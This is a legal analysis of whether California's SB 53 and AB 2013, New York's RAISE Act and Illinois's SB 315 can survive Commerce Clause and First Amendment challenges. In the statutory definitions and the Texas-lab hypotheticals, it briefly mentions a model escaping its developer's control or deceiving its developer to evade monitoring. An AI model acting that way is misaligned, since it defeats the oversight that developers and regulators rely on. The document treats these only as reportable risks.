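# Can State Frontier AI Safety and Transparency Laws Survive Constitutional Challenge?

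## The state laws and how they can be challenged

State frontier AI laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose how they manage the risk of very large harms. California enacted the first in September 2025, New York followed in December 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. All three apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and they place the heaviest duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. An older California law, AB 2013, covers a much wider group of companies and requires each to publish a description of the data it used to train its AI systems.

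Whether these laws are constitutional is an open question, for two reasons. Developers offer the same model to the whole country, usually from one website, so a duty that one state imposes tends to change what they do everywhere. Most of the duties also require developers to tell the public or a state agency something. A developer can therefore argue that the state has intruded on the national market or forced it to speak. Both arguments depend heavily on the wording of the statutes, even on whether a sentence mentions Californians, so this section begins with that wording.

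### The four statutes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York and Illinois copied its definitions almost word for word. The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

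The central term, "catastrophic risk," means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a fall in a company's share price and harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere.

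A "critical safety incident" is something that has already happened. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or bodily injury that results from a loss of control over a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does). It also covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report such deception even if no one is injured.

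Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would soon amend it. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the version she signed covered developers based on the cost of their computing. The agreed amendments replaced that criterion with the $500 million revenue test, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

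Illinois went further than California or New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require an annual outside audit of large AI developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues noted in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to adopt a safety framework and submit to an audit begin only on January 1, 2028. The provision on model reports has no later date of its own, so on a literal reading, large developers must spend 2027 summarizing risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should have little practical effect, since California and New York will both require such a framework by then.

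AB 2013, which California enacted in September 2024, is a different kind of law. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) covers anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, whether or not users pay. The law has no computing or revenue threshold and does not address catastrophic risk.

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the three frontier laws are with one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a de facto national standard. Levi and colleagues, writing about the same Illinois statute in the same month, saw an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. The first view is more accurate for the core definitions. The laws differ in their deadlines, filings and audit provisions, and a challenger who wants to prove a heavy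 burden on interstate commerce will have to rely on those differences.

### The duties, sorted by kind

The table groups the duties by what a developer must do. CA, NY and IL stand for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

| Duty | Who must comply | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty and enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (CA, NY, IL) | Large frontier developers | CA since January 2026, NY from January 2027, IL from January 2028; yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it | The public | CA $1 million per violation; NY and IL $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; Attorney General |
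| Follow the framework (CA, NY, IL) | Large frontier developers | Continuous, from the same dates | None (a duty of conduct) | Same amounts; Attorney General |
| Publish a report for each model (CA, NY, IL) | All frontier developers for basic facts; large ones add summaries of risk assessments | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model; NY and IL from January 2027 | The public | Same amounts, against large developers only; Attorney General |
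| Report critical safety incidents (CA, NY, IL) | All frontier developers | CA 15 days from discovery; NY and IL 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one occurred; 24 hours everywhere if death or serious injury is imminent | The state: CA Office of Emergency Services; NY office in the Department of Financial Services; IL Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General. The 24-hour notice goes to any appropriate authority | Same amounts, against large developers only; Attorney General |
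| Send summaries of risk assessments for internal use (CA, NY, IL) | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state | Same amounts; Attorney General |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements (CA, NY, IL) | All frontier developers, about catastrophic risk; large ones also about their framework | Continuous | Any audience | Same amounts, against large developers only; Attorney General |
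| Submit to an outside audit (IL) | Large frontier developers | Yearly from January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later; 30 days to publish the results | The public and the state, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million; Attorney General |
| File an ownership and contact statement and pay a share of the state's costs (NY, IL) | Large frontier developers | From January 2027; renewal every two years in NY, yearly in IL | The state, which publishes a list of filers | $1,000 a day plus unpaid assessments; the state agency |
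| Publish a training-data summary (AB 2013) | Developers of generative AI for public use, of any size | By January 1, 2026, then before each release or substantial modification | The public | None in the act |

The framework duty requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the document. The laws list ten topics it must cover, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. They set no minimum level of safety for any of these. New York is slightly stricter, since its developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The company writes its own rules and faces a penalty if it breaks them. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends this design as the right starting point,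 arguing that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Because the same duty covers both publishing the rules and following them, a court will have trouble separating the speech from the conduct.

Under all three frontier laws, only large frontier developers can owe the civil penalty, although smaller frontier developers must also publish basic model reports and report incidents. A startup that has trained a very large model and earns $100 million a year therefore has legal obligations but faces no fine under these acts for violating them. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that compared the three statutes, adds that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits. California's law has no such exclusion, and its whistleblower provisions let employees who face retaliation sue their employer and recover attorney's fees.

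Each law exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public-records requests. From these filings, the public gets only a yearly summary of anonymized and aggregated incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

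The Illinois audit slightly reduces that secrecy. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, though the developer can insist on confidentiality and on-site review. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must state in writing whether the developer substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. The audit is the only duty in the table that requires a developer to pay an outsider to form an opinion about it and to post that opinion on its own website.

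The older AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be given as ranges), whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected them. The act does not limit the documentation to those items. It exempts security tools, systems for aircraft operation, and systems made only for federal defense use. It has no counterpart to SB 53's redaction clause, so a developer worried about trade secrets is left to argue over how much detail a "high-level" summary requires. The act also does not name an enforcer. It would likely be enforced through California's general Unfair Competition Law, under which public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice and private parties who have lost money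 or property can seek an injunction.

### The words that connect each law to its state

A state's authority is clearest over what happens inside it, so a challenger will look first for the in-state connection that brings a developer under the law. Each of the four statutes treats this connection differently.

AB 2013's duty applies when a developer's system "is made publicly available to Californians for use," regardless of where the developer trained the system or has its offices.

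Section 1425 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a general scope clause. It limits the whole article to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State," and meeting any one of these conditions is enough. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party but does not define "operating." A model that runs on servers in Texas and answers questions from someone in Buffalo could plausibly count as deployed or operating in New York.

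Illinois borrowed New York's phrase but put it in a different place. Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to keep an up-to-date disclosure statement on file if it builds, releases or runs a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State." The sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports contain no such limit, so a court would have to decide whether the limit in Section 18 affects how they are read or applies only to the filing requirement.

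SB 53's operative text does not require a developer to have any connection to California. The law's findings mention benefits for Californians, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, and "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, without limiting where either happens. Read literally, it would require a company in another country with no California customers to publish a framework. No one expects the state to enforce it that way, and courts commonly assume that a legislature means to regulate only within its own territory. But a judge would have to read that limit into SB 53, whereas New York's legislature wrote it into the statute.

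### The two constitutional clauses

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States." Judges have long inferred that this grant also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, bars a state from discriminating against out-of-state businesses. Discrimination is a minor issue here because the four laws treat out-of-state and local developers alike, except that the RAISE Act exempts academic research only at accredited colleges "in New York State." The serious arguments are that a state is controlling conduct beyond its borders (extraterritoriality) and that the law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits (Pike balancing, named after a 1970 Supreme Court case).

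The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech," and it binds the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. Courts read it to protect both people and companies from being compelled to speak, so a state must justify a law that requires them to make a statement. The kind of statement determines which test a court applies, and that choice will often decide the case before anyone weighs evidence about AI. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and states usually lose. The intermediate Central Hudson test applies to commercial speech, which is speech closely tied to offering or selling a product. It requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The lenient Zauderer test applies to mandated disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. It requires only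 that the disclosure be reasonably related to a government interest and not unduly burdensome.

### Who can sue, and when

A developer need not wait for a fine before suing. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Supreme Court allowed suits before enforcement when the plaintiff intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects, the law forbids it, and the threat of enforcement is credible. When a law compels disclosure, the protected act is staying silent. A large frontier developer that does business in California easily meets this test. But the Attorney General cannot seek SB 53's civil penalty against the startup with $100 million in revenue, so a judge may doubt that the startup faces a credible threat.

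States are immune from most suits in federal court, so challengers instead sue the official who enforces the law, under the doctrine of *Ex parte Young* (1908). In California that official is the Attorney General. In New York and Illinois, a plaintiff challenging the ownership filing would also sue the agency heads, who can impose the $1,000-a-day penalty themselves. An order against officials does not bind private parties, so a win against California's Attorney General would not block an employee's retaliation suit. A developer can also wait for the state to sue and then raise the Constitution as a defense.

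Timing also affects the strength of a case. The RAISE Act will apply to developers from January 1, 2027, and a company that must prepare its filings now can point to present costs. If sued over its audit requirement, Illinois could reasonably argue that no audit is due before 2028, and that federal rules or its own act may have changed by then.

Trade associations and the federal government can sue, as well as developers. A trade association can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, which lets companies avoid the embarrassment of opposing a safety law by name. The federal government can sue a state directly.

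### Facial and as-applied challenges

In an as-applied challenge, a company argues that the law is unconstitutional as the state enforces it, or is about to enforce it, against that company. A facial challenge attacks the law as a whole, so a win has a broader effect but is harder to get. Outside free-speech cases, the challenger ordinarily has to show that the law has no valid applications, or at least that it lacks a plainly legitimate sweep. The First Amendment test is easier to meet, though still hard. The challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial in number relative to its legitimate ones.

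The Supreme Court tightened the requirements for facial challenges in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, had brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. The parties and the lower courts had focused almost entirely on feeds such as Facebook's. In an opinion by Justice Elena Kagan, the Court sent both cases back because no one had worked out whether the laws also covered other services, such as direct messages or payments. A court must first determine which actors and activities a law covers, then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment, and finally weigh the unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones.

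A court would have to examine a very wide range of applications to decide a facial challenge to AB 2013. The act covers chatbots, image generators, coding tools and even products released to the public by two-person companies, and a summary that reveals a valuable secret for one developer may reveal nothing for another. The frontier laws are easier to survey because few companies have trained frontier-scale models. But each law contains several duties, and a court following *Moody* could not strike down all of SB 53 based only on an argument about risk assessments, because the act also requires developers to publish their contact details and the languages their models support.

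Facial challenges under the Commerce Clause look even weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in San Francisco, and California can almost certainly regulate what they do there, so SB 53 has at least some valid applications. An out-of-state developer with few ties to California would do better to challenge the law as applied to itself.

Even if a developer wins a facial challenge, the injunction may protect only that developer. Under *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal court generally may not issue an injunction broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. Another developer could cite the ruling but would have to bring its own suit or belong to an association that had already sued.

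### Preliminary injunctions

Constitutional litigation takes years, so challengers usually first ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while the case proceeds. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), they must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order serves the public interest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, will also accept "serious questions" about the merits instead of a likely win if the hardships tip sharply toward the challenger.

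In speech cases, whether a court grants a preliminary injunction depends mostly on the challenger's likelihood of winning. Courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm, and forced disclosure is an especially clear example because a company cannot take back a secret it has published. Once a challenger shows that the law probably violates the Constitution, the state has little to weigh against that harm.

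The losing side can appeal immediately, so an appeals court may hear a case before trial and with very little evidence. At that stage the court is predicting who will win, and a developer that loses may still win later on a fuller record. Appeals over the RAISE Act would go to the Second Circuit and appeals over the Illinois act to the Seventh, and neither court has to follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions.

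### Striking one clause and keeping the rest

A court that finds one duty unconstitutional considers whether it can sever that duty and keep the rest of the statute. For a state statute, that state's law governs severability. California courts require that the invalid part be grammatically separable, that the remainder work on its own, and that the legislature would have adopted the remainder alone. A severability clause helps establish the last point. SB 53's clause covers both provisions and "applications," which supports blocking the law's application to one developer or one use while leaving the text intact. New York's clause covers even individual sentences. Illinois relies on a general state severability statute. AB 2013 has no clause, but its twelve items are in a numbered list, so a California court could strike one without affecting the others.

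If a court held that California may not compel a developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, the requirements for the basic model report, the incident reports and the framework would all survive, because the summaries sit in their own paragraph. The framework duty is harder to sever because other provisions depend on it. If a court struck the whole duty, the requirement to follow the framework would have nothing to apply to, the ban on false statements about it would serve no purpose, and in Illinois the auditor would have much less to audit. A judge might instead strike only the words about publishing. Developers would still have to write a framework and comply with it, but the public would no longer see it, and legislators who said they wanted transparency might not have passed that version.

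Courts can also sort a law's requirements this way before a final judgment. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that, in a challenge to California's climate-disclosure rules, the Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. The court temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Because a frontier AI law contains many separable duties, a mixed result is at least as likely as a complete win for either side.

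### Which laws had reached a court

By early December 2026, only one of these laws had been challenged in court: AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to stop California from enforcing it. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The court had published no decision as of November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

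There was no reported suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. This is weak evidence that the laws are constitutional, because two of them had yet to take effect and the companies with the clearest standing had reasons not to sue. Zimmermann noted in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315, the Illinois bill, before it passed. Endorsing a bill does not waive a constitutional claim, but it would make it awkward for a company to testify that the law imposes a crushing burden.

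In July 2026, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reported no federal challenge to the California or New York frontier laws, although President Trump had warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that some states were increasingly ignoring that warning. Wilson Sonsini thought the Illinois act might be more exposed to challenge than other AI safety laws because it requires an annual audit.

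## Extraterritoriality: can a state regulate AI development beyond its borders?

Much of what the frontier laws regulate can happen outside the states that passed them. A company that trains and tests a model in a Texas data center and uses it only internally would argue that California has no authority over any of this. The Supreme Court developed this objection, known as extraterritoriality, in cases about milk, corporate takeovers and beer, and sharply narrowed it in a 2023 case about pork.

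### From milk to beer

In the 1930s New York set minimum prices that milk dealers had to pay farmers. About 30 percent of New York City's milk came from other states, so the legislature also banned the sale of out-of-state milk that a dealer had bought for less than the New York minimum. New York refused to license a dealer that bought milk in Vermont at lower prices unless it promised to comply. In the resulting Supreme Court case, *Baldwin v. G. A. F. Seelig* (1935), Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that New York could not "project its legislation into Vermont" by regulating the price of milk there. The law formally governed only sales inside New York, but Cardozo thought it worked like a customs duty because it cancelled the price advantage of Vermont's farmers.

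In *Edgar v. MITE Corp* (1982), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers because its burdens on commerce outweighed its local benefits. The law required a bidder to register its offer and wait 20 days, and it let the Illinois Secretary of State block an offer he found unfair. It covered a target company if Illinois shareholders owned 10 percent of its shares, or if the company met two of three other conditions: a head office in Illinois, incorporation there, or a tenth of its capital there. MITE, a Delaware corporation run from Connecticut, had bid for Chicago Rivet, whose shareholders mostly lived outside Illinois. Justice Byron White also objected that Illinois could stop a bid even if none of the target's shareholders lived in the state, but only three other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it never became binding.

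Seven years later, in *Healy v. The Beer Institute* (1989), a Supreme Court majority adopted much of White's reasoning. Connecticut residents were driving across the border for cheaper beer, so the state made out-of-state shippers swear that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their current prices in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island. Massachusetts already required brewers to post prices a month ahead and hold them. A brewer choosing a February price for Massachusetts therefore had to consider what it wanted to charge in Connecticut in March.

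The Court's ruling went beyond beer prices. It announced that a state may not apply its law to commerce wholly outside its borders, "whether or not the commerce has effects within the State." It told judges to consider a law's practical effect and what would happen if every state passed a similar one. It added that no state may make a merchant seek its approval before doing business in another state. Read literally, the practical-effect test would endanger many ordinary laws, because a large state's product rules nearly always change what manufacturers do elsewhere.

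### What *Ross* rejected and what it kept

California's Proposition 12 bans the in-state sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small stalls. California imports most of its pork, and farmers in other states sued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*, they conceded that the law burdened Californian and out-of-state producers equally. They asked instead for an "almost per se" ban on any law with the practical effect of controlling commerce in another state.

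In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine justices refused to adopt a near-automatic ban on state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce in other states. According to Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo the law firm wrote for an industry group, Justice Neil Gorsuch reread the Court's earlier milk and beer cases as being about laws that controlled prices or tied local prices to those elsewhere. He reasoned that in a connected national market, many valid state laws influence business in other states. This narrower reading disturbed few old results, because the Court had used the principle to strike down state laws only three times, according to *Pork and Windmills*, a law review comment that calls extraterritoriality dead in its subtitle.

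The extraterritoriality doctrine survives at least in part, because a state still may not set prices in another state. Gorsuch also left room for limits that come from the Constitution's structure rather than from the Commerce Clause. The states are equal sovereigns and owe one another's laws some respect (comity), so he thought courts might still have to decide where one state's authority ends and another's begins, whether or not the dispute is commercial. In a footnote about *MITE*, he suggested that a law directly regulating wholly out-of-state transactions might raise this structural question even if it raised none under the Commerce Clause.

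It is unclear how far the structural limit extends. In *Rethinking the Scope of State Power*, University of Dayton law professor Schmitt (2026) thinks *Ross* is best read as a simple territorial rule that gives states full authority inside their borders and none outside. He objects that this rule would let California bar a company from selling there unless it paid all its American workers California's minimum wage, because the law would formally govern only sales in California. He wants courts to ask whether the state has a legitimate interest in the out-of-state conduct. He says other scholars who have examined this part of *Ross* support the ruling.

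Even the territorial rule forbids a state from regulating a deal that takes place entirely outside its borders. The best-known example from California is the Ninth Circuit's *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc.* (2015). A California statute gave artists 5 percent of the price when their work was resold in California or by a seller who lived there. The judges imagined a Californian with an apartment in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. Under the statute, she would owe the royalty even if the sculpture, the artist and the buyer had never been to California. The court struck down the clause covering sales by California residents and kept the rule for sales in California.

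*Sam Francis* is now weaker authority because it relied on broad language in *Healy* that *Ross* later narrowed. But the Ninth Circuit applied much the same test in the pork case. Schmitt recounts that the court held that a law is improperly extraterritorial only if it directly regulates conduct wholly outside the state, and that the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment.

### How appeals courts have read *Ross*

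The clearest win for challengers since *Ross* is the Eighth Circuit's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). Minnesota had banned drug makers from imposing excessive price increases on generic drugs that ended up with Minnesota consumers. The manufacturers sold to national wholesalers, and neither they nor the three largest wholesalers were Minnesota companies. The state conceded that it could penalize a Colorado manufacturer for a sale to a New Jersey distributor if the drugs later reached Minnesota. Because of that concession, the court held that Minnesota was probably controlling prices in transactions wholly outside the state, and that this was enough even though the law did not discriminate against outsiders. It also rejected Minnesota's argument that *Ross* created a presumption in favor of nondiscriminatory laws. The case ended in November 2025, when the U.S. District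 Court for the District of Minnesota entered a final judgment on terms both sides had agreed to.

A federal judge in Illinois reached the opposite result on a similar law. The drug makers appealed, and the case is now before the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois (Georgetown Law, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*). The business lobby argues that Illinois is regulating a sale between two out-of-state parties merely because someone might later resell the drug in Illinois (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Raoul*, 2026). The parties had not finished their briefs in late July 2026, when a court order addressed the drug makers' request for more time to reply (Seventh Circuit, *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul*, 2026).

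Both of those laws concern prices, which *Ross* expressly left off limits, so they reveal little about a law that requires safety reports. Two decisions from the First Circuit, which covers most of New England, are more informative. In 2025 the court upheld Massachusetts's own restrictions on pork sales in *Triumph Foods, LLC v. Campbell*. In July 2026 it struck down an application of a Rhode Island law that let truck dealers protest when a manufacturer opened a competing dealership nearby, even across the state line. BFKN's *First Circuit Rejects Rhode Island's Cross-Border Dealer Reach*, a law firm's account of the decision, explains that the judges distinguished *Ross* because Rhode Island was "directly" regulating a contract between Daimler and its new dealer in Massachusetts.

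The truck case shows that the ban on direct regulation can apply to laws unrelated to prices, but it is only partly comparable to the AI laws. According to BFKN, the First Circuit also relied on the law's protection of local dealers, the new dealership's weak ties to Rhode Island, the effect on truck sales in Massachusetts and the risk of conflicting state rules. The frontier laws protect little or no local industry, and their core definitions are nearly identical. The Rhode Island dealer had also asked for the Massachusetts dealership to be removed, a much greater intrusion than a fine for failing to publish a document.

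### The challengers' argument, step by step

A developer that wanted to use these cases against the frontier laws would argue roughly as follows:

1. A state may not directly regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside it.
2. The frontier laws regulate training and internal use wherever they take place.
3. The frontier laws are therefore invalid.

The ban on direct regulation has good support in the lower courts. Its main weakness is in cases where conduct in one state causes harm in another. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court let Michigan prosecute a man who had helped defraud the state largely from Illinois. The Court said that a state may punish acts done elsewhere if they were "intended to produce and producing detrimental effects within it." In *Ross*, Gorsuch quoted an edited version of this sentence as an example of a limit on the states, but Schmitt points out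 that the original describes the main exception to that limit.

States would rely heavily on *Strassheim*. If a model in Texas helps someone build a biological weapon, or escapes its developer's control and attacks a power grid, the victims could be in Chicago. But *Strassheim* involved harm that someone had intended and had already caused. A lab that trains a powerful model intends no catastrophe and will most likely cause none, so a state that demands a safety framework is regulating the risk of harm. The reasoning is also hard to limit. A catastrophic risk threatens every state, so all fifty could regulate the same Texas lab, and *Healy* told judges to consider the effect of many states passing similar laws. The argument from harmful effects is persuasive when an accident is under way and threatens a state's residents, but much less so as a basis for supervising a company's ordinary work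 in another state. Arnold & Porter reached a similar view of the law after *Ross*, concluding that significant in-state effects may be enough and minimal ones probably are not, though nobody yet knows where the line falls.

Frazier (2025), a University of Texas law fellow, takes a stricter view in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, his testimony to a House subcommittee eleven days before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. He argues that a state's power stops at its border, however large the state. Virginia had about a fifth of the country's population at the founding but no more authority over national affairs than Delaware. He considers state regulation of AI development a worse case than Proposition 12's pork rules, which did not change the product ("a pig is a pig"), whereas a model trained to satisfy one state will differ from a model trained to satisfy another. He argues that no lab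 can afford 50 training runs, so one state's preferences become everyone's. He would let states regulate local uses of AI but leave the regulation of frontier model development to Congress.

Frazier is right that a training run cannot be divided by state, but under *Ross* this supports an extraterritoriality claim less than he suggests. The pork producers also said they could not practically run a separate production line for California, and the Court still rejected their claim. The difficulty of separating markets now matters mainly when courts weigh a law's burdens against its benefits under *Pike*. Frazier's point also applies best to laws that specify how to train a model. The frontier laws let each company write its own framework, and a company can meet three different reporting requirements without changing its model's weights. Frazier himself would allow states to impose disclosure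 duties "in particular contexts."

His proposed division is also a poor account of extraterritoriality, because it would stop California from regulating a training run in San Francisco, entirely within the state's borders. That is an argument for exclusive federal control, which Congress would more naturally establish by statute.

Whether the laws regulate conduct elsewhere depends on the duty. AB 2013 applies when a company offers its system to Californians, and it requires information about work that may have happened in another state. Courts have accepted this kind of requirement for a century. In *MITE*, the Supreme Court plurality contrasted the Illinois takeover law with state "blue-sky" laws, which require people who sell securities in a state to file information about those securities, including ones issued in other states or abroad. The Court had upheld those laws in 1917 because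 they applied only to people dealing in securities inside the state.

The duty to follow a safety framework is different. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before using it internally. A fine for skipping the test would penalize the company for what its engineers did, wherever they work. The intrusion is milder because the company chose the rule, but the state still requires it to have a rule and obey it.

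Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is too broad. A state that may not regulate a lab in Texas may still regulate one within its own borders. The court in *Sam Francis* removed six words and left the rest of the law in force. SB 53 has no comparable phrase, so a judge would either block its application to outside companies or read the statute as not covering them. A federal court unsure of the statute's reach could ask the California Supreme Court. In 2024, the First Circuit asked the Rhode Island Supreme Court about the reach of a state law, hoping to avoid a constitutional question about truck dealers, and the justices replied that the law did apply outside the state.

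### A lab in Texas

Suppose a lab that counts as a large frontier developer trains a model in Texas, where it has all its staff, offices and servers. It uses the model only for its own research and has no customers in California, New York or Illinois. The table shows which duties the lab would owe on a literal reading of each statute, once every provision is in force.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
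|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publish a report for each model | No, because it releases none | No | No, because it releases none |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Send summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Yes | No | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Submit to an outside audit | No such duty | No such duty | Yes |
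| File an ownership statement and pay a share of costs | No such duty | No | No |
| Publish a training-data summary (AB 2013) | No | No such duty | No such duty |

New York's RAISE Act excludes the lab through its scope clause, and California's AB 2013 does not apply because the lab offers nothing to Californians, so neither law raises a constitutional question here. But New York's clause covers models developed "in whole or in part" in the state. If even one engineer wrote some of the training code from an apartment in Brooklyn, the state could argue that the act covers the model, although a judge might well find that connection too thin.

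In California and Illinois, the lab has a strong objection to most of the duties in the table. The audit and the duty to follow a framework are the most vulnerable because they control how the lab works. Before *Ross*, the Seventh Circuit struck down an Indiana law that regulated out-of-state makers of vaping liquid. According to Schmitt, the law's requirements were so detailed that they covered the makers' agreements with employees and contractors. Illinois similarly regulates the terms on which a developer hires its auditor, including how it may pay. The vaping companies at least wanted to sell in Indiana, whereas the Texas lab sells nothing in Illinois.

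The framework and the quarterly summaries require only documents, but the blue-sky cases do not help the states here because blue-sky laws applied to people who did business in the state, and this lab does none. California and Illinois also cannot avoid the problem by pointing out that a lab using its own model makes no sale for the Commerce Clause to protect, because the structural limits that Gorsuch described apply outside commerce too.

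Incident reports give the states their best argument. If the lab loses control of a model that is about to cause deaths in Illinois, the threatened harm is inside the state and the case starts to resemble *Strassheim*. The burden is also slight, since the 24-hour notice can go to any appropriate authority, perhaps one in Texas. Illinois would have a far weaker claim to a report if a model deceived its developer in a Texas office and hurt no one. The ban on misleading statements falls somewhere in between. A state can protect its own residents from deception, but few people in Illinois would rely on the safety claims of a lab that offers them no products or services.

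**The head office moves to California.** If the lab moves only its headquarters to San Francisco, the analysis for Illinois and New York does not change. AB 2013 still does not apply, because the model remains private. But SB 53 becomes much easier to defend. A challenger would cite *Sam Francis*, in which the court reasoned that California could not regulate a hypothetical art collector's sale in New York just because she lived in California. That collector did nothing relevant in California, while people at a lab's head office do much of what SB 53 regulates. They decide which risks are acceptable, write the framework, approve internal uses and publish the results.

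A company could still object to the parts of SB 53 that govern work done only at the Texas site, such as guarding the servers that hold the weights. The majority opinion in *Sam Francis* gives that objection some support, because it rejected Judge Stephen Reinhardt's view, in partial dissent, that California could require its own residents to hand over a share of their proceeds wherever the sale occurred. California would therefore do better to describe SB 53 as regulating decisions made in San Francisco than as regulating San Francisco companies wherever they operate.

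**The lab releases its model to the public.** Now suppose the lab keeps its headquarters in Texas but opens a website where anyone in the country can use the model. All four statutes apply, and the lab also owes model reports and a training-data summary. The geographic objection largely disappears for duties tied to that model, because each state is regulating a product offered to its own residents. Even though it was writing for an industry client, Arnold & Porter says states are on "relatively firm ground" when they regulate AI that is developed, deployed or sold within their borders. Whether a developer could instead block users from one state is a question for *Pike* balancing.

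It is less certain that releasing one model in a state lets that state supervise the lab's other models. Suppose the lab also has a newer model that never leaves Texas. New York's scope clause refers to the frontier model, so the most natural reading leaves the newer one outside the act. California and Illinois define their duties by developer, and would expect the framework and the quarterly summaries to cover internal use of the newer model too. They would argue that the company does business in the state. Arnold & Porter doubted that this would justify regulating out-of-state AI work whose effects in the state are minimal. The states could reply that a catastrophic risk is not minimal, but how likely a harm must be before it counts as an effect remains unsettled.

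**The lab publishes the weights.** Finally, suppose the lab runs no website for users but posts the model's weights for anyone to download. It then can't tell where people run the model. If a hospital in Albany installed it, the model would be "operating" in New York because of the hospital's action. Minnesota lost in *Ellison* partly because it held manufacturers responsible for where other companies took their drugs.

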